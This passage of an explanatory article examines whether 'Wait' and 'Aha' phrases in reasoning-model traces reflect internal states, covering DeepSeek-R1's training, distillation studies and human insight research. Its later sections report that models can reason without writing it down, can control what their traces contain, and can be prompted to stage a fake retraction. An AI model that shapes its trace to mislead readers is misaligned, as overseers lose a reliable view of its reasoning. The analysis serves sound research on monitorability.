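# "Eureka" expressions in language model outputs: reports of internal states or imitations of human text

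## What are "Eureka" expressions in a model's output, and what is in dispute?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write "Wait", "Aha!" or "Now I see it" while they work on a problem. A person who writes those words usually means that they have just noticed or understood something. Researchers disagree about whether anything comparable happens inside a model and, if it does, how the words relate to it.

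The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in its January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*. The model had to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. It squared both sides, squared again, and got a fourth-degree equation in $x$. Later it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it returned to the original equation to rework it step by step.

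The published excerpt ends a few lines after the announcement. In those lines, the model repeats its earlier first step, squaring both sides, and then proposes squaring them again. If there was a new idea, it came after the excerpt ends.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote in their caption that the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone", and they called the passage an aha moment for themselves as well. In the body of the paper, though, "aha moment" refers to a stage of training at which the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's reflections. They took that jump as a distinct change in how the model reasons. The same label therefore covers one sentence in one output and a count of the word "wait" over a whole training run. Both are facts about the model's text, not measurements of its internal states.

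### How a model comes to write anything

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. A model produces "Aha!" in the same way it produces "the". To compute the probabilities, the model uses a stack of layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers, called activations, into new lists. If a model has an "internal state" when it writes "Aha!", that state consists of activations.

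A base model is one that developers have so far trained only to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of the reasoning traces of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, reports that R1-Zero's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A corpus of that size contains many examples of people writing "wait" and "aha".

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. DeepSeek applied this directly to the base model, a procedure known as zero-RL. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and each attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the designated tags. The training method then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

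$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 are correctly formatted. Each correct attempt then has an $A_i$ of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. This value applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct attempt contains three "waits", training makes all three more likely, along with everything else in the attempt, whether or not they helped. Over the run, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. The reward had no term for "wait", and researchers still disagree about whether training created the habit of writing it or amplified one that the base model already had.

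A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before its final answer. Many researchers call it a chain of thought, while Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it more neutrally as a stream of synthetic text. Developers tend to describe traces in mental terms. The template that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero introduced an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind". OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and "recognize their mistakes". That is a reasonable description of how the text looks, but it isn't evidence about what produces the text.

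Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, its general-use model, on thousands of examples with what the company calls a conversational, human-aligned thinking process. This is fine-tuning on traces, in which a model learns to reproduce reasoning that another model or a person wrote. Some of the examples came from R1-Zero and had been corrected by human annotators. Marjanović and colleagues therefore warn that R1's human-sounding patterns may come in large part from the selection of data, and that the model did not necessarily rediscover them by itself. The warning applies less strongly to R1-Zero, which skipped this fine-tuning.

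### "Aha" and "wait" are different kinds of phrase

An insight expression, such as "Aha!" or "Now I see it", signals a sudden realisation. A revision marker, such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively", signals a second look at earlier work. R1-Zero's famous sentence contains both, which may be one reason people conflate them. Someone who writes "Now I see it" implies that they have had an idea, whereas "Wait" implies only a doubt, which may turn out to be unfounded.

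Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which R1 repeatedly signals a second thought but keeps the same answer. The problem is to find how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 gets 3 almost at once. It then writes "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here", goes over the question again, and gets 3. After "hold on", it checks whether "half that much" could mean half of something else, and again gets 3. After "Alternatively", it tries half of the total, drops that reading, and settles on 3.

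In a harder example, rechecking leads R1 from the right answer to wrong ones. R1 has to count the ways to seat 8 people at a round table when three of them insist on sitting together. It gets the correct answer, 720, on its first pass. After an "Alternatively" it gets 240, and many cycles later, after a "Wait", it gets 480. Marjanović and colleagues use "rumination" for R1's habit of returning to points it has already examined. They conclude that this constant re-examination is not the faithful process monitoring that people do when they track their own progress. Their evidence concerns revision markers, and little of it bears on "Aha!".

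Coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, write something close to an insight expression when they report finding a bug. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, includes a sample progress update that begins "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." Anyone can check such a message against the code. If the message is correct, the agent has found the bug, but it is still unclear whether anything sudden happened inside the model when it did.

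### Five things that "the model had an insight" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from people defending different claims under one sentence. There are at least five.

1. The model copied the wording from human text. People write "Aha!" in places like this one, and training taught the model to do likewise.
2. A particular internal state triggers the wording. Something in the activations precedes "Aha!" and is missing when the model writes other things. To look for it, researchers can use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a piece of information (the coming answer, say) from the activations. They can also use steering: they add a chosen direction to the activations and see whether the phrase becomes more likely.
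3. Writing the phrase changes later computation. The obvious test is to remove or replace the phrase and let the model carry on from there.
4. The phrase is an accurate introspective report. It describes the model's own state correctly, and it does so because that state caused it.
5. The model feels something when it writes the phrase.

The first claim doesn't refute the rest, although people often argue that it does, on the grounds that the model produces "Aha!" only because humans do. Where a speaker learned a word is a separate question from what prompts them to use it on a given occasion. Children learn "ouch" from other people, for example, and still say it when something hurts.

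Copying human text even gives some reason to expect that something in the model triggers the word. People tend to write "wait" after something has gone wrong, so a model that computed nothing about whether the preceding lines contained an error would predict the word badly. But the model could also use a simpler cue. If "wait" usually follows an interim answer in the training text, the model could learn to write it after interim answers, right or wrong, and R1's trace about the robe looks rather like that. We can't tell from the trace which explanation is correct, because both would produce the same words.

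An internal state can trigger a phrase without the phrase accurately reporting that state. Suppose that a model's activations contain a clear signal before every "Wait", and that the signal means "an interim answer has just ended". That state would trigger the word, but "Wait" suggests doubt, which the signal doesn't represent. A phrase is an introspective report only if the state that causes it is also the state it describes, and showing this is much harder than showing that some state triggers the phrase. Separate experiments test whether models can observe their own states at all.

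The claim about later computation is trivially true. Once the model has written "Wait", the word is part of the input to every later step, so the activations at those steps will differ at least slightly from what they would have been. The important question is whether this difference affects the final answer, which doesn't depend on whether the other claims are true. A "Wait" merely copied from human text might still lead the model to a better answer, because in human writing a correction tends to follow the word. An accurate "Aha!" might also come too late to change the answer.

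No experiment reported here tests whether a model feels anything, and even positive results on all the other claims would not settle that question.

### How reliable is a human "aha"?

People who doubt that models have insights are usually comparing them with humans, so the human case needs a closer look. Psychologists mean something fairly specific by insight. *Insight problem solving is not that special* sets out the usual account. The solver gets stuck. The solver's representation of the problem then changes, outside awareness, and a solution surges into consciousness along with complete confidence that it is right. Inner speech does not do the work. The legend behind the word "Eureka" fits this pattern: Archimedes slid into his bath, saw the water rise, and shouted. Quanta Magazine's *How Your Brain Creates ‘Aha’ Moments and Why They Stick* (2025) cautions that the tale may be apocryphal,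 and offers a smaller specimen that works on most people. Which word combines with each of pine, crab and sauce? (Apple.)

R1-Zero's equation happens to have a restructuring of this kind available. As an equation in $x$ it is of the fourth degree and unpleasant. As an equation in $a$ it is only quadratic:

$$a^2-(2x^2+1)\,a+(x^4-x)=0$$

This gives $a=x^2+x+1$ or $a=x^2-x$. The original equation requires $x\ge 0$ and $a\ge x^2$, so the second case would force $x=0$, which $a>1$ rules out. The first leaves a single solution, $x=\tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)$, which is therefore also the sum. A person who suddenly thought to solve for $a$ instead of $x$ would have had good reason to write "aha". That switch does not appear in the part of the trace that DeepSeek published.

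In humans, a feeling of insight is some evidence that an answer is correct. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, more than 420 people solved word puzzles and said whether they had reached each answer by insight or by analysis. On puzzles of the pine, crab and sauce type, their insight answers were correct 63% of the time on average, and their analytic answers 38%. Insight answers were also more accurate on two other kinds of puzzle, but on one of these they were correct only 38% of the time, compared with 19% for analytic answers.

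It is less clear why insight answers do better. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* cites one explanation from Carola Salvi and colleagues, who had found the same advantage with anagrams, picture puzzles and fragmented drawings. In their account, a solver relying on insight has no answer to give until the unconscious work finishes and a solution appears. Analysis can stop halfway, and a solver who is short of time will then submit a guess. On this view, the gap partly reflects bad guesses from unfinished analysis, not just some special quality of insight.

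The feeling also doesn't identify the process that produced the solution. In *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, insight-related feelings predicted correct solutions across several types of problem, but the researchers could not tell whether people had used a distinct insight process or had only felt an "aha" alongside a correct answer. The problem doesn't identify the process either. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, people tried to work out how magic tricks were done and reported insight in 29% of 971 trials. The researchers say a viewer could solve the same trick by sudden realisation or by slow, step-by-step deduction.

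People have false insights. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 participants 37 magic tricks and asked them to rate every solution they came up with for its "Aha!" and for suddenness, certainty, surprise, pleasure, relief and drive. Some wrong solutions also came with an "Aha!" Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, tried to produce false insights through priming, in which earlier exposure to related words makes certain answers come to mind more readily.

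An "aha" moment can even make an unrelated claim seem truer. *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* reports that people rated statements about the world as truer when they had just worked on an anagram that was part of the statement. Ratings were highest when they had solved the anagram with an aha moment. In a second experiment that varied the timing, the effect appeared only when the aha moment and the statement coincided, though the statistical interaction needed to confirm this was not significant.

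So the human standard is lower than it sounds. People also say "Aha!" before wrong answers, so a model's doing so doesn't rule out that it is reporting an internal state. A fair test would compare how often answers are right with the phrase and without it. Even if answers with the phrase were right more often, the mechanism would remain unknown, as it does for people. Human reports do have one advantage, because a participant who ticks "Aha!" on a form is presumably describing an experience, while it is disputed whether a model's phrase is linked to any internal state at all.

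### What users actually see

Most people who read an "Aha!" in a commercial product are not reading the model's reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer Claude models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens and offers a summary on request. According to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, a model may generate anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. The guide's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is a paragraph written in the first person.

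An "Aha!" in such a summary may come from the original trace or from the summariser, and a summary without one doesn't show that the trace had none. This is a large part of why research relies so heavily on DeepSeek-R1 and other models with open traces. Marjanović and colleagues found that the written reasoning of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is much like R1's, while that of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss follows a very different pattern. Results about R1's "Wait" may therefore not apply to the models that most people use.

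A second complication is that some reasoning may never become words. In an ordinary Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, the computation for one token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps can follow one another before the model has to write something down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several laboratories, concludes that long serial chains of reasoning have to pass through the written trace. This supports the claim that the words affect later computation when a problem is long enough, but it applies to the trace as a whole, and a single "Aha!" inside the trace could still have no effect.

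Recurrent depth loosens this limit. A model with this design, also called a looped Transformer, sends its activations through some of the same layers more than once before it produces a token, so it can do more computation per token. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed such a technique to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, OpenAI's researchers objected to the alarm that followed, saying the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put Astra's depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's model from 2023. If that figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone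 so concerned about it?*, notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. On 5 December 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped Transformer.

Factors other than looping also let models do more without words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written trace, and that base models that predict text better also reason better without one. It also found that reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. OpenAI had already reported in Astra's system card that Astra controls its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both trends weaken the trace as evidence about insight. A model that can solve a step without writing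 it out may have changed its answer well before any "Aha!" appears, and a model that can shape its trace can include or omit the phrase for reasons unrelated to the problem.

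## How does training on human writing produce them?

When people work through a problem in public, on a forum or in a recorded think-aloud session, they tend to say "wait" just after a mistake and "aha" just before the step that solves the problem. Both words are rare in textbooks, whose writers edit out the mistakes. A language model trained on all this text learns the words and, to some extent, where people use them.

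### What it takes to predict "wait"

During training, the model predicts each next token in text that people have already written. If it gave the writer's actual next token a probability of $p$, its loss at that point is $-\log p$, which is large when the model confidently predicted a different token. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

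Here is an example with invented numbers. In some collection of worked solutions, one line in ten contains a slip. After a faulty line, the writer's next word is "Wait" 20% of the time. After a correct line, it is "Wait" 1% of the time. A model that can't tell faulty lines from correct ones does best by giving "Wait" the same probability everywhere:

$$0.1\times 0.20+0.9\times 0.01=0.029$$

A model that detects slips can give "Wait" a probability of 0.20 after a faulty line and 0.01 after a correct one. A simpler method is to predict "Wait" from the type of calculation, without checking the arithmetic. Suppose 30% of the lines contain a long multiplication, and 80% of the slips fall in those lines. A model using this method could write "Wait" after 6% of the long multiplications and 1.5% of the other lines.

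| What the model detects | Average loss per line | Share of its "Waits" that follow a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 10% |
| Long multiplications | 0.124 | 18% |
| Slips | 0.100 | 69% |

(The loss here counts only whether the next word is "Wait", and uses natural logarithms.)

Recognising slips cuts the loss by about 23%, so training favours a model that does it. The multiplication trick achieves only a little over a fifth of that reduction. Imitating the word well therefore requires some sensitivity to errors, but the degree can vary. A real model may stop near the middle row, and only tests can show how far a particular model has got.

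"Aha" is harder to predict than "wait". The mistake that prompts a "wait" is usually already in the text, so the model has everything it needs to predict the word, whereas the idea behind an "aha" usually appears after it, and the earlier text may show little except that the writer is stuck. A model could predict "aha" fairly well from how long the writer has been stuck. It could do better by working out whether a solution is now within reach, which the text doesn't state. Once "Aha!" is in the text, the most likely continuation is something that looks like a key step, so the model will write one whether or not it had computed such a step beforehand.

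### Planted errors in half-trained models

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a paper from the company Essential AI, looked for this sensitivity in base models, before any reinforcement learning. It tested 40 published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from the open model family OLMo-2. The models had 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

Researchers took problems from six collections covering arithmetic, code, logic and trivia. For most of them, they had a stronger model add small errors to a correct solution so that it led to a wrong answer. They then gave a checkpoint the problem and the flawed solution, added "Wait," at the end, and let it continue. One 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, trained on only 198 billion tokens, continued with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

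In 231 of 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a collection, the checkpoint recovered from at least one planted error. This test was very easy to pass, since one success was enough even on the arithmetic collection GSM8K, which had 9,070 spoiled solutions. A correct answer also counted as reflection even if the checkpoint wrote nothing about a mistake. The trend is better evidence. Accuracy rose with the amount of computation spent on training, with an average correlation of 0.76 (on a logarithmic scale of computation), and the rate at which checkpoints explicitly acknowledged an error also rose on most of the collections.

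The researchers also varied the prompt word on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. In condition A they added nothing after the spoiled solution, and in condition B they added "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with a bare "Wait," turned out to be a mixture of the two:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e\cdot \text{acc}_B+(1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_A$$

Here $e$ is the share of outputs in which the checkpoint acknowledged a mistake after "Wait,", and $\text{acc}_A$ counts correct answers given without such an acknowledgement. So "Wait," alone helped to the extent that the model followed it by admitting an error. When the model did so, it performed about as well as if someone had told it about the mistake.

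The checkpoints had more trouble with their own errors. When the researchers replaced the spoiled solutions with a checkpoint's own failed attempts, the number of pairings with at least one recovery fell to 154 of 240. On GSM8K, the rate of admitting an error still rose with training (a correlation of 0.75), but accuracy hardly did (0.26). The models learnt to admit errors well before they learnt to correct them. This is partly due to the design, which kept only problems that every checkpoint of the same size had failed.

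The study concerns revision markers, but the researchers supplied every "Wait," themselves, so they measured what a model does after the word, not when it would write it. They also added it only to reasoning that had gone wrong. A model that responded to every "Wait," by admitting a mistake and starting again could have scored well without detecting any error, and a comparison with correct solutions would have exposed this. Some of the outputs are hard to explain that way, however, because they identify the specific error, such as that the missing item is a cow.

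Nobody knows which documents models learn this behaviour from. The Essential AI researchers were surprised to find so much of it in models trained on ordinary web text, and they leave the search for its source to future work.

### How DeepSeek-R1 got its voice

DeepSeek-R1 learned its style partly from internet text and partly from text that DeepSeek commissioned to teach it that style. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive for the model's first fine-tuning examples, its "cold-start" data, as "primarily product-driven". It says users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's first-person thoughts.

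DeepSeek kept the R1-Zero traces that were readable and ended in a correct answer. It showed a language model the annotators' conversational rewrites as samples, had the model restyle more traces in the same way, and had people check the results. As a result, R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should. They write that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

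After training a model on the cold-start examples and then with a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had it write about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then trained the original base model on these new examples, as Marjanović and colleagues point out. The final R1 therefore inherited no parameters from the model that had learnt the conversational style. At that stage, it learnt the style by predicting text the earlier model had written.

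One of these examples, which DeepSeek prints in full, contains some instructive uses of "Wait". The task is to minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

for positive numbers $a_k$ that add up to 17, and to find the $n$ for which the minimum is a whole number. After a long calculation, the trace arrives at $\sqrt{n^4+289}$. This is correct, but the next line is "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". The check finds nothing wrong. A model that trains on text like this learns that "Wait" often follows correct lines too, which in the invented example would mean raising the 1%.

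An earlier "Wait a second" in the same trace introduces a real idea. Each square root is the length of a sloping segment, so the sum is the length of a path from $(0,0)$ to $(17,n^2)$. The shortest such path is a straight line, which immediately gives the minimum, $\sqrt{17^2+n^4}$. If any moment in the trace deserves an "aha", it's this one. But the model drops the idea within a few lines and reaches the same formula by calculus.

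The style spreads further when developers fine-tune smaller models on a reasoning model's traces, a practice called distillation. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found words like "wait" and "maybe" throughout a distilled model's outputs, but almost never in those of DAPO-32B, a zero-RL model.

### Comparing chatty models with plain ones

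If distillation passes on the style, comparing distilled models with ordinary ones might show what the style does. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared four pairs of models in *Understanding Aha Moments*. Each pair had one model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and one ordinary instruction-following model from the same family. The distilled models, which they call "aha models", had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All the models worked on knights and knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to find out who is lying, and Countdown puzzles, in which the solver has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

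The models differed most clearly in the first word of each sentence. The distilled models favoured "Okay", "Hmm", "Alright" and "Wait", while the ordinary models favoured words such as "First", "Determine" and "According". The distilled models also preferred "I" to "we", which Yang and colleagues think suggests greater self-awareness. DeepSeek's own account offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that annotators rewrote the cold-start traces in the first person and the distilled models picked up the habit.

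Yang and colleagues next computed the average probability that a model gave to the words of each sentence it wrote. Sentences such as "Is that possible?" or ones beginning with "Wait" had low probabilities, while sentences that restated the puzzle had high ones. The researchers interpreted low probability as uncertainty, but the uncertainty may be about wording. There are many ways to word a second thought and few ways to repeat a fact given in the puzzle, so the probabilities would differ even if the model had no doubt about the mathematics.

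They also built a measure of tone. At the start of each sentence, they added up the probabilities of a list of human-sounding openers ($P_A$) and of a list of plain reasoning openers ($P_R$), and took

$$\text{RASM}=\log\frac{P_A}{P_R}$$

(leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). A value above zero means that the human-sounding words are more likely. The average rose with the difficulty of the puzzle in both kinds of model, but it passed zero only in the distilled models. The gap between the two kinds is partly a product of the method, since the researchers chose the words by looking at what distinguished the two kinds of model. The rise with difficulty is more interesting because it means that something about harder puzzles makes these words more likely, though the reason could simply be that there are more interim results to go back over.

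The analysis of internal layers is the weakest part of the study. The researchers tested whether the last-token activations in each layer clustered by puzzle difficulty. They concluded that ordinary models separate difficulty levels better in deeper layers, while distilled models separate them clearly at first and less clearly later. Their measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. All the scores they report lie between −0.045 and 0.0103. In the larger of the two distilled models for which they give figures, the "well-defined" early clustering has a score of 0.0071, so there was hardly any separation to lose in later layers.

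Even with stronger numbers, this design couldn't show that something happens inside the model when it writes an exclamation, because it compares one model with another rather than the moment before a "Wait" with other moments in the same trace. The two models in a pair also differ in everything that distillation changed, not just their tone. Nearly all the evidence is about revision markers and chatty openers, despite the "Aha" in the title.

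Distillation seems to change more than a model's wording. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* describes training a crosscoder, a tool that finds directions in the activations of two related models so that researchers can compare them. For several kinds of reasoning, including self-reflection, the directions in distilled models differed markedly from those in the models they started from. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only adds words like "Wait" without changing the model's internal workings, but it is again a comparison of models.

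### Can a model benefit from the style alone?

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, deliberately tried to copy the style. In about 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model, they sorted the phrases that mark a turn in the reasoning, which they call pivots, into four types. "Wait" and "Oh" signal the recognition of an error, "Let me check" signals verification, and "What if" signals a new approach. The fourth type includes "Now I see how", so this is one of the few studies to cover insight expressions.

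Lippmann and Yang then instructed GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to solve problems using all four. Their prompt included "Wait—" and "Now I see how—" as examples, along with an instruction to backtrack as much as possible. They discarded wrong answers, which left 18,242 imitation traces, and matched these with the same number of genuine traces from R1. They then trained three smaller models on each set. Both sets raised scores well above the starting point, and the results from imitation traces came close to those from genuine ones and sometimes equalled them. Ministral 8B more than tripled its AIME score with either set. Scores improved even when the imitation traces were altered to lead to wrong answers.

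The paper concludes that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns. I think the main comparison isn't enough to show this, because GPT-4o's traces contain real mathematics as well as pivots. To isolate the effect of style, the comparison should also include a model trained on GPT-4o's solutions without the pivots.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, came closer to separating the two. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the same data or with traces that ended in wrong answers. They averaged each model's scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

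| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct traces without "wait" and similar keywords | 63.0 |
| Correct traces with 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| Correct traces with all digits random | 2.7 |
| Correct traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1 |

Removing every sentence with a keyword lowered the score by 3.3 points, but most of that drop may be noise, since removing only a fifth of those sentences lowered it by 4.0. Shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain. The gain therefore depended on steps that follow from one another, and the model could learn from those even when "wait" hardly appeared in the traces.

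Models trained on the shuffled traces also began over 92% of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Shuffling had put those words where they had no connection to an error, and the models reproduced them there. This is a clear case of the words appearing without the event they usually accompany. It also fits the invented example, since a model learns only whatever link between "Wait" and errors its training text contains.

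Another explanation for the gains from wrong answers doesn't involve "Wait". In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT, an ordinary chat model, and found that even solutions with wrong final answers could improve performance more than correct solutions written by people. They suggest that text from another model is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the small model would write anyway, and that a solution with a wrong answer often contains many valid steps. In support of the first reason, they found that training on a language model's paraphrases of the human solutions worked better than training on the originals. Correctness still mattered on harder material. On Countdown puzzles, Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

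A student model can also copy the length of its teacher's reasoning without learning what determines it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares how many tokens models use on problems with how long people take to solve them. The correlation was 0.64 for teacher models trained with reinforcement learning. It was much weaker for distilled students, which copied only the length.

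Models can express a realisation because a prompt tells them to. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which is about restyling a model's outputs so that other models learn less from them, includes a prompt for a "dead-end" style. It instructs the model to reach a specific wrong answer first, then notice that it's wrong, retract it with a phrase like "Hmm, that doesn't add up", and solve the problem properly. The retraction in such a trace does follow an error, but a reader couldn't tell that the prompt had called for both.

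### The role-play account

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that when a chatbot says "I" and describes its own states, we should treat it as playing a character. A base model continues text as the internet would, and the internet is full of characters who talk this way. The chatbot's character may have beliefs and fears, but they think it would be a mistake to ascribe them to the underlying model. On this view, "Now I see it" is a line spoken by a character who is solving a problem.

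Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then asks it to reveal the object. If the chatbot generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden monologue would fix this, because the model could write the object down there. Reasoning traces are such monologues, but an "Aha!" usually comes before the idea it introduces, so the idea may not have been written down yet.

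The best reply is that for some activities, playing the part and doing the thing are the same. Although an actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, one who plays an accountant and correctly adds up a column of figures on stage, without a script, has added up the figures. In the same way, a model that continues "Wait," by naming the forgotten cow has found the omission, even if it is imitating someone else's voice. Shanahan and colleagues concede something similar about actions, saying that once a chatbot can send email, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does so starts to look "a little moot". They also wrote their account for base models, and say that fine-tuning, which R1 and its successors have undergone extensively, may start to break down the distinction between the model and its characters.

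The reply is more convincing for "Wait" than for "Aha!", because a model can succeed or fail at finding an error, while writing "Now I see it" accomplishes nothing by itself. Still, the twenty-questions trick suggests a test. A researcher could stop a model right after "Now I see it" and generate fifty continuations. If they propose many different ideas, the model had not settled on one when it wrote the phrase. If they all propose the same idea, the model had probably settled on it by then, and repeating the procedure from a few lines earlier would show whether it had only just done so.

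## Does reinforcement learning invent them or inherit them?

R1-Zero, which was not fine-tuned on traces, wrote "wait" far more often at the end of its training than at the beginning. Human text can teach a model the word, but that doesn't explain the increase. The evidence on whether reinforcement learning created this habit or amplified an older one mostly concerns revision markers, especially "wait", and very little of it concerns "Aha!".

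### DeepSeek's case for emergence

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that reflection and self-verification "appeared to emerge organically" during reinforcement learning. It attributes the new ways of reasoning to the training because the reward put no constraints on the reasoning itself.

Two counts in their supplement support this. The first covers ten reflective words chosen by three experts: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The number of these words in the model's answers rose five- to sevenfold over the run. The second count covers only "wait", which was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400.

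The first count is weaker evidence because the answers also got longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The average correct answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206, both increases of about eightfold. If answers grew by a similar factor in the text that DeepSeek counted, the ten words did not become more common per page.

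Length can't explain the rise of "wait", which went from almost nothing to frequent use, but a change in the token limit may explain its timing. DeepSeek cut off every answer at 32,768 tokens until about step 8,200, then raised the limit to 65,536. Its researchers attribute a jump in both accuracy and length to this change. An answer that hits the limit before it is finished can't earn the reward for correctness, so habits that lengthen answers are more likely to be rewarded once the limit rises. The spikes in "wait" begin at about the same point. The published curves can't show whether the model discovered the habit itself or the change in settings caused it.

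DeepSeek also concedes in the supplement that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek didn't deliberately add text from other models. The training data, which came from web pages and e-books, included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers infer that the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces, which allowed it to propose plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among. This is close to saying that R1-Zero inherited its material.

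### What the training method can reinforce

DeepSeek's method for scoring each solution against the rest of its group is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Take a group of eight solutions to one problem, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one (leaving out the reward for formatting). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct solution gets a score, or advantage, of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every word in a solution shares its advantage, so what happens to "wait" depends on which solutions it appears in. Assume that it appears at most once in each:

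| Solutions that contain "wait" | Sum of advantages | Effect on the word |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong | +1.15 | Favoured |
| One correct, three wrong | 0 | Breaks even |
| Three wrong | −1.73 | Discouraged |
| None | No term | No direct reinforcement |

Reinforcement learning makes "wait" more likely if the solutions that contain it are right more often than the group as a whole, which here means more than 25% of the time.

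The last row bears most directly on the dispute. GRPO learns only from solutions that the model has written, so it cannot reward a word that never appears, however useful that word might have been. (The word's probability can still drift, because an update that makes some words less likely makes all the others slightly more likely.) It can reward a rare word, though. R1-Zero's training used 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million in all. Even if these averaged only 1,000 tokens, a word that the model wrote once in 400,000 tokens would have appeared about 13,000 times.

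The full objective adds two brakes:

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big]$$

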